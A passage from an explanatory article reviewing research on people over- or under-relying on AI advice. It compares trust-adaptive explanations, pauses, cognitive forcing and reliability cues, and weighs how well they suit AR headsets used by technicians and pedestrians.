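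Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When trust was above 8, the assistant therefore gave reasons why it might be wrong, and when trust was below 5, it gave reasons in favour of its answer. In a test with a real language model, over-reliance at high trust was 42% with these reasons and 56% without them. Under-reliance at low trust was 44% with them and 65% without them.

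A ten-second pause with the advice in view also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason tried showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice only when trust was low, to stop people from rejecting good advice. This didn't help, but the test provides little evidence about whether delaying advice reduces over-reliance.

These results are promising, but the approach is not yet practical for glasses because few wearers would rate their trust after every arrow. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's interactions with the AI, but the estimates were too inaccurate to reliably identify moments of high or low trust. The comparisons also cover only moments of high or low trust, and the help may have changed when those moments occurred.

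A system can also adapt to the user's ability instead of their trust. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), the system estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right and adjusted the advice or the order of the steps accordingly. This reduced over-trust without causing under-trust, and people were neutral about how demanding it was. A wearer's ability would be harder to estimate on a task for which the glasses have no record of their performance.

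The table compares the main designs. A dash means there is no clear result to give.

| Design | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click, choose first or wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | Lower | Probably higher | 30 s extra per decision when waiting | Seems more complex |
| AI's route drawn on the maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Lower in hard mazes | – | – | Easier to check than written directions |
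| Choose first (Spillner and colleagues) | Higher | – | About 19% longer | – |
| Questions from the AI (Chen and colleagues) | Possibly lower | Unclear | – | Less easy to use |
| Check each step (He and colleagues) | Lower when advice misleads | Possibly higher | – | High if people must also reflect |
| Reasons against the advice at high trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Lower | No equal increase | – | – |
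| Pause at high trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Lower | No equal increase | 10 s extra per pause | – |

### What could work in a headset?

Liu and colleagues, who ran the coffee experiment, point out that the earlier studies of AI advice they reviewed used desktop displays. Tests of cognitive forcing in headsets are hard to find, but some other designs have at least partial evidence from headsets.

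| Design | Type of evidence | Main result or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a picture of the target in view | Headset | Fewer errors with correct cues, but no fair test of a picture beside a wrong arrow |
| Mark an area instead of a point | Helmet display | Imprecise cues helped people find targets, but the effect on rejecting wrong cues is unclear |
| Show the evidence next to the mark | Screen | Less over-reliance in hard mazes |
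| Delay the advice | Screen | Mixed results |
| Use less realistic marks | Proposed for headsets, with related screen tests | People read plain symbols more accurately |
| Hide marks when stakes are high | Proposed, with screen tests of marks on request | No clear benefit from marks on request in mammography |
| Train people with visible errors | Screen | People recognised a badly calibrated AI but did no better overall |
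| Show how reliable the source has been | Proposed for headsets | Best way to display it unknown |

For tasks that involve finding an object, keeping a picture of the object in view is probably the best candidate. It would let people check the arrow against the picture instead of a fading memory, which they had to rely on in the brick experiments, and it needs no pause. But the picture has to come from a source other than the AI's guess, such as a parts catalogue. Otherwise, if the AI has misunderstood which part the wearer needs, it may show a picture of the wrong part and an arrow that matches it.

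Marking an area can make people look without asking them a question. If a circle surrounds six valves, the wearer has to read the numbers to find the right one. Warden and colleagues estimated 0.4 seconds per object, so this would take roughly a second longer than using an arrow to one valve. An area also tolerates small tracking errors that could move a point onto the next valve. The circle would help little if the valves had no numbers or the right one was outside it.

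Like the highlighted maze route, evidence next to the mark could make advice easier to check. An overlay could show the expected valve number so the wearer can compare it with the number on the valve. But people in Graz still followed many wrong instructions with the manual open, so having the evidence somewhere in view isn't enough. Putting the relevant line of the manual beside the part might help, but it would also add clutter.

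Delaying the advice makes more sense for choices with a few known options, such as which exit to use, than for searching. Someone who has to find the object before the arrow appears loses most of the time the arrow would have saved.

Hiding marks when the stakes are high would make people look for themselves, but it would also remove the help when they may need it most. In the maze experiment, people over-relied less when they knew that more money depended on the answer, which suggests the milder option of showing the marks but telling people what is at stake. If the system had a record of which valves are dangerous, it could show a short warning that a valve controls a high-pressure line, which might make a technician check the arrow.

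Training and less realistic marks are harder to recommend on present evidence. Training that includes errors could show people what a mistake looks like, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. Number labels would probably have helped in the coffee experiment, but perhaps only by making queues easier to check.

Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, propose putting a small reliability cue beside each detection in a headset. The score would be

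reliability = *α* / (*α* + *β* + *γ*),

where *α*, *β* and *γ* are the amounts of evidence that supported the source, contradicted it or were unclear. A detector with eight confirmed reports, one contradicted and three unclear would score 8/12, or 67%. When reliability fell or sources disagreed, the headset could prompt the wearer to confirm or override the detection.

This would give people a reason to check particular sources more carefully. But the score reflects a source's past performance, so a detector that had been right all morning would still have a high score when it made its first mistake.

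### Ten seconds is a long time on the street

A ten-second wait for advice is harmless to someone answering science questions at a desk, but in that time a pedestrian walks about 14 metres and a car at 50 km/h travels about 140. The advice may be useless by the time it appears, or the wearer may have to stop and wait for it.

Questions can also distract the wearer. A prompt such as "Are you sure this is the right exit?" gives them something to read and a task to do, and tasks seem to be a large part of why people with overlays miss other events. A question meant to stop someone from following a wrong arrow could make them miss a cyclist. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and reduce performance even when people are writing with AI. Wilchek and colleagues favour brief cues because people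 in search and rescue or military work can't stop to read long explanations.

The delays also add up. Suppose a technician sees 100 arrows in a shift, five of them wrong, and a ten-second pause before each arrow reduces the share of wrong ones they follow from 60% to 45%. The pauses take nearly 17 minutes in total and prevent 0.75 mistakes on average, or about 22 minutes per mistake prevented. That delay is worthwhile if a mistake would flood a building, but not if the technician would only fetch the wrong box from a shelf.

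Designers could save most of this time by adding pauses only before steps that are dangerous or hard to undo, when the wearer is usually standing still. A technician can confirm the valve number with a hand already on the wheel, and someone leaving a building can compare exits before starting to walk. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people to decide first only when the AI has low confidence. That would miss the AI's confident mistakes, and wearers might assume an arrow without a pause is safe, just as readers might assume unmarked text is safe.
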